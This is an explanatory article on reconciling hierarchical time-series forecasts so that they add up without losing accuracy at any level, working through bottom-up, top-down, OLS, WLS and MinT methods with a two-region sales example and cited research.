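# Balanced hierarchical forecasts: making forecasts add up without losing accuracy at any level

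## Hierarchies, forecasts that do not add up, and what balance requires

A hierarchical time series is a collection of series in which some are sums of others. A retailer's total sales are the sum of its regions' sales, and each region's sales are the sum of its stores' sales. National electricity demand can be broken down by region, town and meter. *Forecast Reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) reviews uses in economics, energy, tourism, retail and demography. It also treats time as a hierarchy, since twelve monthly figures add up to a yearly one. The recorded data in a hierarchy add up by construction, but forecasts of the same series usually do not.

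Suppose a firm sells in two regions, A and B. Head office forecasts total sales of 100 for next month, while the regional offices forecast 60 and 50. Each forecast may be sensible on its own, but the three cannot all come true, because 60 and 50 make 110. These are base forecasts, meaning that each was made for one series without regard to the others. The discrepancy is the parent's base forecast minus the sum of its children's, here 100 − 110 = −10. A set of forecasts is coherent if it has no discrepancy anywhere, and reconciliation means adjusting base forecasts to make them coherent.

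Balanced forecasts must add up, and no level (all the series at one degree of aggregation, such as all regions) may be less accurate than its own base forecasts by more than chance could explain. Adding up is not enough, because a forecast of zero for every series also adds up. Most papers use the terms "coherent" or "reconciled", which cover only the first requirement. The term "balanced hierarchy" instead describes the shape of the tree. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a tree in which every path from top to bottom has the same length.

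### Why separate forecasts disagree

There is one ideal case in which separate forecasts agree by themselves, and Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, start from it. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional expectation, the average outcome given what the forecaster knows. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so if all three forecasters in the example share the same information $\Omega$,

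$$E(y_{\text{Total}} \mid \Omega) = E(y_A \mid \Omega) + E(y_B \mid \Omega),$$

whatever $\Omega$ contains. A discrepancy of −10 therefore means that the forecasters drew on different information, or that at least one of them missed the expectation.

Usually both are true. Head office may know about a national advertising campaign, and the manager of region A about a rival shop that is closing. The same problem arises when software makes the forecasts, because the standard practice is to fit a model to each series using only that series' own past. Both the information and the models then differ. The textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* simulates three products, one with a clear trend, one with clear seasonality and one with neither. Both patterns are faint in the total, so automatic model selection chooses a flat forecast for it. The first two products get a rising line and a seasonal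 wave, and the product forecasts therefore don't add up to the forecast for the total.

Noise alone is enough to stop forecasts from adding up. Simple exponential smoothing forecasts each series as a weighted average of its past values, with recent values counting most. The forecasts add up exactly if every series uses the same weights, but not if the weights are estimated separately from histories that each have their own random variation.

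Planners need the forecasts to agree because different people act on different levels. A distribution centre hires staff for its total volume across all products, a store manager orders single items, and the finance department budgets revenue for the whole company. If the regions stock up for 110 while finance plans for 100, their plans conflict. Li and colleagues add that visible contradictions erode trust in the forecasts generally.

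The requirement that forecasts add up applies to mean forecasts, but not to quantities such as the stock level that covers demand nine times out of ten. High demand in one store often coincides with low demand in another, so a warehouse serving both needs less safety stock than the two stores would need separately.

### The summing matrix and the general form

A matrix holds the adding-up rules. Let $b$ be the list of bottom-level values and $y$ the list of all values, totals included. Then $y = Sb$, where $S$ is the summing matrix. For the two-region firm,

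$$\begin{bmatrix} y_{\text{Total}} \\ y_A \\ y_B \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} y_A \\ y_B \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each row of $S$ stands for one series and each column for one bottom-level series, with a 1 wherever the column's series counts toward the row's. The entries can also be numbers other than 1. For example, a bakery that wants its total flour demand from its forecasts of two kinds of muffin would enter the flour per muffin. The structure doesn't have to be a single tree either, and a company that splits its sales both by product and by region adds rows for both. $S$ can get very large. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on open-source forecasting software, includes a test on the full hierarchy of the M5 competition, a contest on Walmart's retail sales. That hierarchy has 42,840 series on twelve levels, 30,490 of them at the bottom,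 and storing every entry of $S$ would take 9.7 gigabytes.

Write $\hat{y}$ for the list of base forecasts and $\tilde{y}$ for the reconciled ones. The general form is

$$\tilde{y} = S\,G\,\hat{y}.$$

$G$ turns all the base forecasts into one revised forecast for each bottom-level series, and $S$ adds these up. Because the adding up comes last, the result is coherent whatever numbers $G$ contains. Linear methods differ only in their choice of $G$. (Li and colleagues write $P$ for $G$, while *Mapping matrices*, in OTexts' free online textbook, uses $P$ for the product $SG$.) The formula also works for probabilistic forecasts. A forecaster draws many sets of values from the forecast distribution and applies $SG$ to each (*Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, 2026).

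### Forecasting at one level only

The oldest methods avoid the discrepancy by taking forecasts from a single level and deriving the rest.

Bottom-up forecasting keeps the most detailed forecasts and sums them. In the example,

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

where the column of zeros deletes head office's forecast. The outcome is 60, 50 and a total of 110. No information disappears through aggregation, and known causes such as a price cut enter where they belong, at the level of the single product. The method is also robust, in that one bad forecast damages only its own series and the totals above it. Its weakness is the data. A single item in a single store may sell nothing on most days, and a seasonal pattern that is plain in the category total can be invisible in such a record. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2021), in *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation*,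 say that bottom-up usually performs poorly for highly aggregated series.

Top-down forecasting does the reverse. It keeps the total of 100 and splits it by shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ that sum to one:

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} p_A & 0 & 0 \\ p_B & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

OTexts' *Single level approaches* gives three ways to set the shares. The first averages each region's past shares, and the second divides each region's average past sales by the average total. If region A sold 10 out of 20 units in one month and 30 out of 100 in the next, the first gives it 40% and the second 33%. The third takes the shares from the base forecasts. Region A's share is then 60/110, and the regional forecasts become 54.5 and 45.5. The third way tends to work best, since historical shares ignore any shift under way.

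Top-down forecasting needs little modelling when the shares are historical, and it tends to give reliable totals. It suits products that sell in small numbers and shares that are stable, such as those of shoe sizes. But any error in the total passes down to every part, and the total doesn't show patterns specific to one product. Prices are also hard to include because they apply to single products, and averaging them by future sales requires the product forecasts that the method is meant to produce.

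Middle-out forecasting starts from a level in between, adds up from there and splits downward. Suppose each region now has two stores, 1 and 2 in region A, 3 and 4 in region B. $G$ then gives each store a share of its own region's forecast. With $\tilde{b}_1$ to $\tilde{b}_4$ for the stores' forecasts,

$$\tilde{b}_1 = p_1\,\hat{y}_A, \qquad \tilde{b}_2 = p_2\,\hat{y}_A, \qquad \tilde{b}_3 = p_3\,\hat{y}_B, \qquad \tilde{b}_4 = p_4\,\hat{y}_B,$$

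where $p_1 + p_2 = 1$ and $p_3 + p_4 = 1$. The columns of $G$ that belong to the total and to the stores hold only zeros. The middle level has steadier data than the bottom, and a promotion across a whole brand is easy to model there. Below it, the problem of choosing shares returns. The method also needs a strict tree, because splitting downward requires each series to have one parent.

All three methods rely on the base forecasts from a single level and either ignore those from the other levels or use them only to set shares. A $G$ without columns of zeros uses the forecasts from every level. With such a $G$, if the firm trusted its three forecasts equally, it would get about 103.3, 56.7 and 46.7.

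### Errors that can be checked

Economists faced the adding-up problem before forecasters did. During the Second World War, Richard Stone and James Meade built Britain's national accounts, in which every outlay by one party must also appear as an inflow to another. Statisticians estimate the two sides from separate sources, and the estimates do not match. Deaton (2008), in *Stone, John Richard Nicholas (1913–1991)*, credits the two men with "an interlocking system of balanced national accounts", where "balanced" means that the entries agree. *The Precision of National Income Estimates* (Stone, Champernowne and Meade, 1942) introduced a measure of precision for each component, so that an adjustment could take account of which figures were less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues stress a large difference from forecasting: nobody ever learns the true value of a component of national income, whereas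 a forecaster eventually sees the actual sales. A forecaster can therefore estimate reliability from past errors and check whether an adjustment helped.

An error is the actual value minus the forecast. If the regions sell 57 and 47, the total is 104, head office's error is +4, and each region's error is −3. The bottom-up total of 110 has an error of −6, the sum of the regional errors.

Bias is the average error over many forecasts, and variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. The mean squared error combines them:

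$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A forecaster whose errors average 3, with a variance of 16, has a mean squared error of 25, the same as an unbiased forecaster with a variance of 25. A little bias can therefore be worth accepting if it reduces the variance enough.

The two behave differently under addition. Biases add. Variances add too, but with an extra term for errors that move together:

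$$\text{Var}(e_A + e_B) = \text{Var}(e_A) + \text{Var}(e_B) + 2\,\text{Cov}(e_A, e_B).$$

Suppose both regional forecasts are unbiased with an error variance of 50, and head office's own forecast is unbiased with a variance of 80. If the regional errors are uncorrelated, the bottom-up total has a variance of 100, so it is less accurate than head office's forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because both regions misjudge the same economy, the variance rises to 150. If the correlation is −0.5, as when customers drift unpredictably from one region's shops to the other's, the variance falls to 50 and the bottom-up total is more accurate. In a large hierarchy, bias matters more than variance. If a hundred products are each over-forecast by 1 unit on average, with independent errors whose standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 5, the total is too high by 100 on average,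 while its standard deviation is only 50.

Bottom-up forecasts are unbiased whenever the bottom-level base forecasts are. According to OTexts, top-down forecasts are biased even if every base forecast is unbiased. Suppose region A has expected sales of 70 and region B of 30, and the firm splits an unbiased total forecast of 100 equally between them. The total stays unbiased, but the forecast is on average 20 too low for A and 20 too high for B. Calculating the shares from forecasts reduces this bias but does not remove it, because the average of a ratio of two noisy numbers generally differs from the ratio of their averages.

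Comparing accuracy across levels requires error measures that do not depend on the size of the series, because a miss of 50 is trivial for a country and enormous for a shop. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value. It is undefined when sales are zero, and the forecasts that minimise it do not add up. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) usually avoids the problem with zeros. It divides the average absolute error by that of a naive method on past data, usually one that repeats the last value or the value from a season earlier. A MASE of 0.8 means the average error is a fifth smaller than the naive method's. The most direct measure for the second test of balance is the reconciled forecasts' error at a level divided by the base forecasts' error at the same level. A ratio above 1 means reconciliation made the forecasts at that level less accurate.

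Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes (2023), in *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts*, also recommend using several evaluation periods and considering the forecast horizon and the decisions that depend on each level. A reply, *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* (2022), accepts most of this but objects that much of it applies to any mixed set of series, hierarchical or not. That seems right, though a hierarchy is the only case where improving one forecast requires the forecaster to change the others.

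### The two tests applied

The three-product example in *Forecasting hierarchies* has three years of monthly history and one further year for checking. Its mean absolute errors are:

| Method | Product A | Product B | Product C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 178 | 65 | 122 | 340 |
| Top-down, historical shares | 203 | 150 | 168 | 206 |
| Reconciliation using all four forecasts | 130 | 43 | 104 | 220 |

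Every row is coherent, so all three methods pass the first test. The base errors needed for the second test are already in the table, because bottom-up does not change the product forecasts and top-down does not change the total. They are 178, 65 and 122 for the products and 206 for the total. Bottom-up fails on the total, where its error is 65% larger than the base error, and top-down fails on all three products. Reconciliation cuts the products' errors by between 15% and 34%. The chapter compares it with bottom-up, which it beats everywhere. Its error for the total is 220, or 7% above the base error, assuming the same flat forecast went into the reconciliation. Over twelve months of simulated sales, that difference could easily be luck, so reconciliation at worst narrowly fails the second test.

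An average over all series would have hidden it. In the M5 data, 71% of the series are at the bottom level and only one is the grand total, so a plain average mostly measures accuracy for single items in single stores. *The Nixtlaverse* therefore scores the top series separately and warns that putting forecasts into a form ready for reconciliation does not guarantee better accuracy. Accuracy losses at particular series are common enough that *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection* sets out methods to prevent them. Series with poor base forecasts improve the most, while some others get worse, so the paper proposes choosing which series' forecasts take part in the adjustment.

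## Adjusting every forecast according to its reliability

A single-level method requires choosing a level, and decades of research failed to settle which is best. *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) reviews the dispute. Grunfeld and Griliches argued in 1960 that a direct forecast of the total may be more accurate because detailed data contain many errors. Orcutt and colleagues argued in 1968 that adding up the data loses too much information and that bottom-up forecasting does better. Later studies supported one side or the other, depending on the shape of the hierarchy, the forecast horizon and how the errors are correlated.

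Hyndman and colleagues avoid the choice by forecasting every series and using all the forecasts, which keeps both head office's knowledge and the regional managers'.

Adjusting forecasts in a separate step also gives forecasters more freedom in choosing their models. Van Erven and Cugliari (2015), in *Game-Theoretically Optimal Reconciliation of Contemporaneous Hierarchical Time Series Forecasts*, recommend making the best possible forecast for each series without worrying about the sum, then adjusting the forecasts so that they add up. A model of national electricity demand can then use data that exist only at the national level, and each region can have whatever model suits it. Building the adding-up rule into the models would tie them together and might make each of them worse.

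The second step should change the base forecasts as little as possible, because they contain everything the forecasters know. Beyond these forecasts, the firm knows only that next month's sales of A and B will add up to the total. OLS, WLS and MinT all make the smallest change that gets the forecasts to add up, but they measure the size of a change differently.

### Equal weights: OLS

OLS reconciliation measures a change by its square and counts every series equally. For base forecasts of 100, 60 and 50, the task is to find regional forecasts $x_A$ and $x_B$ that minimise

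$$(x_A + x_B - 100)^2 + (x_A - 60)^2 + (x_B - 50)^2.$$

At the minimum both derivatives are zero, so $2x_A + x_B = 160$ and $x_A + 2x_B = 150$. The solution is 56.67 for A and 46.67 for B, with a total of 103.33. The total has risen by 3.33 and each region has fallen by 3.33, which is a third of the discrepancy.

For any hierarchy, the same calculation minimises the squared length of $\hat{y} - Sb$ over all possible bottom-level forecasts $b$. The derivative is zero when $S'(\hat{y} - Sb) = 0$, where $S'$ is $S$ with its rows and columns exchanged. Solving for $b$ and adding up gives

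$$\tilde{y} = S(S'S)^{-1}S'\hat{y}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G = (S'S)^{-1}S'.$$

The term $S'\hat{y}$ adds up, for each bottom-level series, the base forecasts of all the series that contain it: 100 + 60 = 160 for A and 100 + 50 = 150 for B. The matrix $S'S$ counts overlaps. In the example it is

$$S'S = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix},$$

because each region counts toward two series and the two regions have one series, the total, in common. Its inverse removes the double counting.

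Multiplying everything out gives the weights that each base forecast receives:

$$SG = \frac{1}{3}\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

In the first row, the new total is two thirds of head office's 100 plus one third of the regions' 110. In the second, the new forecast for A is two thirds of A's own 60 plus one third of 50, the value the other two forecasts imply for A (100 − 50). Nguyen and colleagues stress that OLS can be read this way, as an average of a direct and an indirect forecast. This connects reconciliation with a finding, going back to Bates and Granger in 1969, that averages of several forecasts can be more accurate than the individual forecasts.

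Hyndman and colleagues give the OLS weights for a total with $K$ children, which move every series by $1/(K+1)$ of the discrepancy. Equal adjustments are reasonable if the series are alike, but sales series rarely are. If the regional forecasts were 107 and 3 instead of 60 and 50, OLS would still take 3.33 off each, and the small region's forecast would become −0.33.

The 2010 paper defended equal weights with a statistical argument, which treats the base forecasts as noisy readings of the expected sales:

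$$\hat{y} = S\beta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\beta$ is the list of expected bottom-level sales and $\varepsilon$ is the coherence error, the gap between each base forecast and the expected value. If the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of $\varepsilon$ were known, generalised least squares (a regression that weights observations by their reliability) would give the best unbiased estimate of $\beta$. Hyndman and colleagues had no good way to estimate $\Sigma$ in a large hierarchy, so they assumed that the errors roughly add up. They proved that generalised least squares then gives the same estimate as OLS, which does not require $\Sigma$.

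Van Erven and Cugliari find this defence of OLS too weak. If the errors added up exactly, the base forecasts would already be coherent and every choice of $\Sigma$ would give the same answer, but in their experiments the choice clearly mattered. The objection seems right, but it affects only the statistical defence. OLS still gives the coherent forecasts closest to the base forecasts, whatever the errors look like.

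### Weights from error variances: WLS

Suppose the firm has kept records, and the error variances are 4 for head office's forecast, 9 for region A's and 3 for region B's. Moving all three by the same amount now looks wrong, since A's forecast is the least reliable. WLS divides each squared change by that series' error variance $w$:

$$\frac{(x_{\text{Total}} - \hat{y}_{\text{Total}})^2}{w_{\text{Total}}} + \frac{(x_A - \hat{y}_A)^2}{w_A} + \frac{(x_B - \hat{y}_B)^2}{w_B}.$$

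A given change therefore costs little in a forecast that is often far off and a lot in one that is usually close. Minimising this sum subject to $x_{\text{Total}} = x_A + x_B$ gives, with $d$ for the discrepancy,

$$x_{\text{Total}} = \hat{y}_{\text{Total}} - \frac{w_{\text{Total}}}{w_{\text{Total}} + w_A + w_B}\,d, \qquad x_A = \hat{y}_A + \frac{w_A}{w_{\text{Total}} + w_A + w_B}\,d,$$

and the corresponding expression for B. Each series absorbs a share of the discrepancy in proportion to its error variance. The variances sum to 16 and the discrepancy is −10, so the total rises by 4/16 of 10, A falls by 9/16 of 10 and B falls by 3/16 of 10:

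| | Total | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecast | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Error variance | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| OLS | 103.33 | 56.67 | 46.67 |
| WLS (here also MinT) | 102.5 | 54.375 | 48.125 |

The older methods are extreme cases of this formula. If $w_{\text{Total}}$ is very large, the total absorbs the whole discrepancy and the result is bottom-up. If $w_{\text{Total}}$ is zero and the regions' weights are their own forecasts, 60 and 50, the result is 54.5 and 45.5, the same as top-down with shares from the base forecasts. *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) proves that least squares and splitting by shares are equivalent in this way for a restricted class of problems. Least squares is more general because it also works when hierarchies overlap, as with sales by product and by region. The paper solves such a problem at a scale of billions.

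### Why unbiased forecasts stay unbiased

The derivation of MinT starts by restricting which adjustments to consider. Suppose the base forecasts are unbiased, so that their average equals the expected sales, $S\beta$. The average of the reconciled forecasts $SG\hat{y}$ is then $SGS\beta$. It equals $S\beta$ for every possible $\beta$ only if

$$SGS = S.$$

An equivalent condition is $GS = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. In other words, if a forecaster adds up a list of bottom-level forecasts with $S$ and then applies $G$, the original list must come back. The OLS weights meet this condition. If the regional forecasts are $a$ and $b$, their total is $a + b$, and $G$ gives back

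$$\frac{(a + b) + 2a - b}{3} = a \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(a + b) - a + 2b}{3} = b.$$

Top-down forecasting with fixed shares fails the condition, and is therefore biased, because it generally changes regional forecasts even when they already add up to the total.

An adjustment $SG$ that satisfies the condition is a projection, meaning that it makes forecasts coherent and leaves already coherent forecasts unchanged. Principato, Stoltz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* that projections are the only linear coherent adjustments that keep unbiased forecasts unbiased, as long as expected sales could take any value.

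A projection does nothing to remove bias that is already there. Because the actual sales add up, they satisfy $SGy = y$, and the reconciled errors are

$$y - \tilde{y} = SG(y - \hat{y}).$$

The adjustment therefore mixes the average errors the same way it mixes the forecasts. If head office's forecasts of the total are 6 too low on average and the regions' forecasts are unbiased, OLS leaves the total 4 too low and makes each region's forecast 2 too low. The natural remedy is to correct the bias before reconciling. Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021) tried this on Australian tourism flows in *Forecast reconciliation: A geometric view with new insights on bias correction*, and found that correcting the bias and then reconciling gave better forecasts than either step alone.

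### The smallest error variance: MinT

WLS ignores correlations between errors. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019) include them in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*. Their method chooses the projection that gives the smallest error variance after reconciliation, rather than the one that changes the forecasts least. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* calls this method the current state of the art for reconciling point forecasts.

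Let $W$ be the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors. Since the reconciled errors are $SG$ times the base errors, their covariance matrix is $SGWG'S'$. Its diagonal holds the error variance of each series, and the sum of the diagonal, called the trace, is the total error variance. Minimising the trace subject to $GS = I$ gives

$$G = (S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}.$$

The inverse $W^{-1}$ gives unreliable forecasts a small weight and accounts for correlations between their errors. Multiplying by $S'$ adds up, for each bottom-level series, the weighted forecasts of all the series that contain it. The factor $(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}$ divides by the total weight and removes double counting, as $(S'S)^{-1}$ does in OLS. If $W$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to OLS. If $W$ has variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it reduces to WLS, which is why the two methods agree in the example.

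Principato and colleagues give a short proof that no other $G$ satisfying the condition gives any series a smaller error variance than MinT does. Any such $G$ equals MinT's plus some matrix $A$ with $AS = 0$. When this sum is substituted into $SGWG'S'$, the cross terms contain $AS$ and vanish, leaving MinT's covariance matrix plus $SAWA'S'$. This added term is itself a covariance matrix, so the numbers on its diagonal, which add to the series' error variances, can't be negative.

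The proof also shows that the $G$ that minimises the sum of the variances minimises each variance individually. Ando and Narita (2022), in *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation*, illustrate this with national accounts, where GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. GDP forecasts attract the most attention, so a forecaster might want to give errors in GDP extra weight, at the expense of the components. The extra weight would not change $G$, which already minimises the variance for GDP and for every component.

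An equivalent formula gives the change to each base forecast directly. Let $U$ have one column for each adding-up rule, with 1 for the parent and −1 for each bottom-level series below it. For the firm, $U'$ is $[1, -1, -1]$ and $U'\hat{y}$ is the discrepancy. Then

$$\tilde{y} = \hat{y} - WU(U'WU)^{-1}U'\hat{y}.$$

Here $U'WU$ is the variance of the discrepancy, 16 in the example, and $WU$ holds the covariance of each series' error with the discrepancy, up to sign. Series whose errors contribute more to the discrepancy are adjusted more. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) derives the adjustment in this form and traces it to Stone and colleagues' work on national accounts.

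Correlations matter because not every error contributes to a discrepancy. Suppose each region's sales contain unpredictable swings with a variance of 20, and each of the three base forecasts also misses the expected value by an independent amount with a variance of 3. The error variances are then 43 for the total and 23 for each region, so WLS would have the total absorb 43/89, or 48%, of the discrepancy. But an unpredictable swing in region A's sales causes the same error in A's forecast and the total's forecast, so it has no effect on the discrepancy, which comes entirely from the three misses. Because the misses have the same variance, each forecast should absorb a third of the discrepancy, and MinT gives exactly the OLS result.

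Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, proves this in general. The covariance matrix of the base errors is $W = S\Omega S' + \Sigma$, where $\Omega$ covers the unpredictable part of the bottom-level sales and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the coherence errors from the 2010 regression. Because $U'S = 0$, the first term cancels, so $W$ and $\Sigma$ lead to the same adjustment. $W$ is more practical because forecast errors are on record for every series. Past data cannot determine $\Sigma$, as Wickramasuriya and colleagues showed in 2019. The firm sees only one number a month, the discrepancy, while $\Sigma$ has six distinct entries.

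The theory makes a strong assumption about the base forecasts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the forecast errors must average zero given the past of every series in the hierarchy. A forecast for A that uses only A's own past violates this whenever B's past would have helped to predict A. MinT is still the best projection on average in that case, provided that $W$ contains the average squared errors and average products of errors, but another combination of the forecasts may be better.

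### What the methods guarantee

Some published guarantees hold for every possible outcome, and others only on average over many forecasts. Some apply to a sum over all series, and others to each series separately.

| Method | What cannot be worse than for the base forecasts | Holds | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | Sum of squared errors over all series | In every outcome | Actual values that add up |
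| WLS and MinT | Sum of squared errors over all series, weighted by $W^{-1}$ | In every outcome | Actual values that add up |
| MinT | Expected squared error of each series | On average | Unbiased base forecasts and the true $W$ |

The guarantee for OLS follows from geometry. Think of the firm's three forecasts as a point in space, with one axis for each series. The points whose coordinates add up form a flat plane, and next month's actual sales will be somewhere on it. The base forecasts are a point off the plane, and OLS moves them to the nearest point on it, along a line at right angles to the plane. The base forecasts, the reconciled forecasts and the actual sales then form a right-angled triangle, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

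$$\|y - \hat{y}\|^2 = \|y - \tilde{y}\|^2 + \|\tilde{y} - \hat{y}\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squares. If the regions sell 57 and 47, the base errors are 4, −3 and −3, and their squares sum to 34. The OLS errors are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33, and their squares sum to 0.67. The difference is 33.33, which is also the sum of the squared changes that OLS made. The firm can calculate this gain before the month begins, because it does not depend on the sales.

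The gain is in the sum of squared errors, and the forecast for a single series can still get worse. Suppose regions A and B sell 62 and 48, for a total of 110. The base errors are 10 for the total, 2 for region A and −2 for region B, and their squares sum to 108. OLS reduces this sum to 74.7, again by 33.33, but region A's error grows from 2 to 5.33.

MinT raises the plain sum of squared errors in this case, from 108 to 114.4. Its geometry is the same except that it divides the squared distance along each axis by the variance, and the guarantee applies to this weighted distance. Measured that way, the firm's loss falls from 26.8 to 20.5. Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues show, for a whole class of such distances, that a projection improves accuracy if the loss function uses the same distance as the projection. Wickramasuriya shows that the plain sum can grow at most by a factor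 of the square of the largest singular value of $SG$, which measures how far the matrix can stretch a list of errors. That value is 1 for OLS and greater for every other projection. For the firm's MinT weights, the square is 1.24, so the sum of squared errors can increase by at most 24%.

With the error variances that the firm has recorded, a total error of 10 would be very rare. Averaging over all outcomes gives these error variances:

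| | Total | Region A | Region B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 4.00 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 16.00 |
| OLS | 3.11 | 4.78 | 2.78 | 10.67 |
| MinT | 3.00 | 3.94 | 2.44 | 9.38 |

MinT has the smallest variance in every column. This is a theorem in Wickramasuriya, and it implies that the base forecasts cannot have a smaller variance than MinT for any series. For example, one projection keeps head office's 100 and region B's 50 and sets region A to the difference, 50. The total's error variance under that projection is still 4, and MinT's is no larger than any projection's, so it is at most 4. The same reasoning works for every other series.

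OLS has no such guarantee for individual series. If the variances were 1 for the total and 9 for each region, OLS would increase the total's variance from 1 to 2.4, although the sum of the variances would still fall. MinT's guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory, because it requires the true $W$ and a firm has only an estimate.

### Weights as costs: the game-theoretic result

Van Erven and Cugliari arrive at the same formula without any statistics. They imagine a game in which the forecaster chooses coherent forecasts $\tilde{y}$ and an opponent then chooses the actual sales, subject only to the adding-up rule. The forecaster pays the loss of the new forecasts minus the loss of the base forecasts. The loss is a sum of squared errors with a weight $a_i$ for each series, which reflects how costly errors in that series are:

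$$V = \min_{\tilde{y}} \max_{y} \left\{ \sum_i a_i (y_i - \tilde{y}_i)^2 - \sum_i a_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 \right\}.$$

The forecaster's best move is the coherent point nearest to the base forecasts in the weighted distance. The value of the game is

$$V = -\sum_i a_i(\tilde{y}_i - \hat{y}_i)^2,$$

which is never positive. The opponent cannot make the total weighted loss any higher than it was for the base forecasts, and the further apart the base forecasts were, the larger the guaranteed gain. The result requires no unbiased forecasts, no known variances and no assumption about how the sales arise. It permits methods such as the lasso, which deliberately biases its estimates to make them more stable.

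With equal weights this is OLS, and with weights of 1/4, 1/9 and 1/3 it gives the MinT forecasts for the firm. Van Erven and Cugliari call the match a formal coincidence, and the weights' different meanings matter in practice. In their method, a planner who considers errors in the total especially harmful gives it a high weight, and the total then moves very little, even if head office forecasts badly. In MinT, as Ando and Narita's argument shows, how harmful an error is plays no part, and a bad forecast moves a lot. MinT suits a forecaster with good records of past errors, who can do well on average at every series at once. Van Erven and Cugliari's method suits a forecaster without such records, who can only seek protection in every outcome, and that protection depends on which errors matter most.

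The method can also use prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the actual value with a stated probability. In the experiments, the regional forecasts must stay within their intervals. If the intervals have zero width, the regional forecasts cannot change, and the result is the bottom-up forecast.

One experiment simulated two regions whose random variation cancelled out in the total, making the total much easier to forecast. When errors in the total counted ten times as much as errors in each region, OLS increased the weighted loss by 80% over the base forecasts, while the new method reduced it by 45%. OLS's guarantee did not apply because OLS weights all errors equally and the loss did not.

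Van Erven and Cugliari also used half-hourly demand data from the French supplier EDF, for 17 tariff groups and their total. With equal weights, OLS reduced the loss in 2009 by 0.19%, bottom-up by 0.98% and the new method by 1.62%. The new method without intervals would be identical to OLS here, so the intervals account for its entire advantage over OLS. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because Van Erven and Cugliari chose the width of the intervals by searching for the best result on the same 2009 data.

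### Estimates of the error covariance matrix

Every version of the formula needs some $W$, and only its proportions matter. Doubling every entry of $W$ leaves $G$ unchanged. Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Reconciliation in R*, describe free software that offers all the usual choices:

- Equal (OLS): every series has the same error variance and no two errors are correlated. This needs no past errors.

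- Structural: a series' error variance is proportional to the number of bottom-level series it contains. The firm's variances are then in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, and the forecasts become 105, 57.5 and 47.5. This needs no past errors either, and it is correct if the bottom-level errors are uncorrelated and equally large and the errors higher up are their sums.

- Variance (WLS): each series gets the variance of its own past errors, and all correlations are zero.

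- Sample: $W$ is the full covariance matrix of the past errors, with every correlation as the data show it.

- Shrunk: the sample matrix with its correlations pulled toward zero.

The formula for the last one appears in *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series* (2021), which describes it as the most effective of the estimates that Wickramasuriya and colleagues considered:

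$$\hat{W} = (1 - \alpha)\,\hat{W}_s + \alpha\,\hat{W}_d.$$

$\hat{W}_s$ is the sample matrix, $\hat{W}_d$ is the same matrix with its off-diagonal entries set to zero, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The result is the variance estimate at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the sample estimate as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

The past errors usually come from one-step forecasts, such as those for the next month. For forecasts further ahead, Wickramasuriya and colleagues assume that the whole matrix grows by a single factor as the horizon lengthens. The factor cancels, so the same $G$ applies at every horizon. The assumption fails if, say, the regions' forecasts worsen faster with the horizon than the total's.

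The adjustment is usually easy to compute, at least for the simpler choices of $W$. Wickramasuriya reports that OLS or WLS can reconcile nearly 5.5 million series in under ten minutes. Estimating $W$ is harder. For the 42,840 series of the M5 competition, the full matrix has about 918 million distinct entries, far more than can be estimated reliably from a few years of sales records, and a poor estimate can cancel the theoretical gain.

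## Protecting the forecasts or levels that matter most

When a firm has only an estimate of $W$, MinT can make some forecasts worse, often including the total. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) cites three earlier studies in which reconciliation made the top-level forecast less accurate. Planners often care most about the total, so some forecasters would keep the forecasts they trust and change only the others.

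Forecasters also have reasons other than accuracy to protect some forecasts. An expert may have corrected the forecasts for the total and a few important products, using knowledge that past errors don't reflect. For an item that sells once a month, zero may be the best forecast for any given day, and reconciliation would usually make it nonzero.

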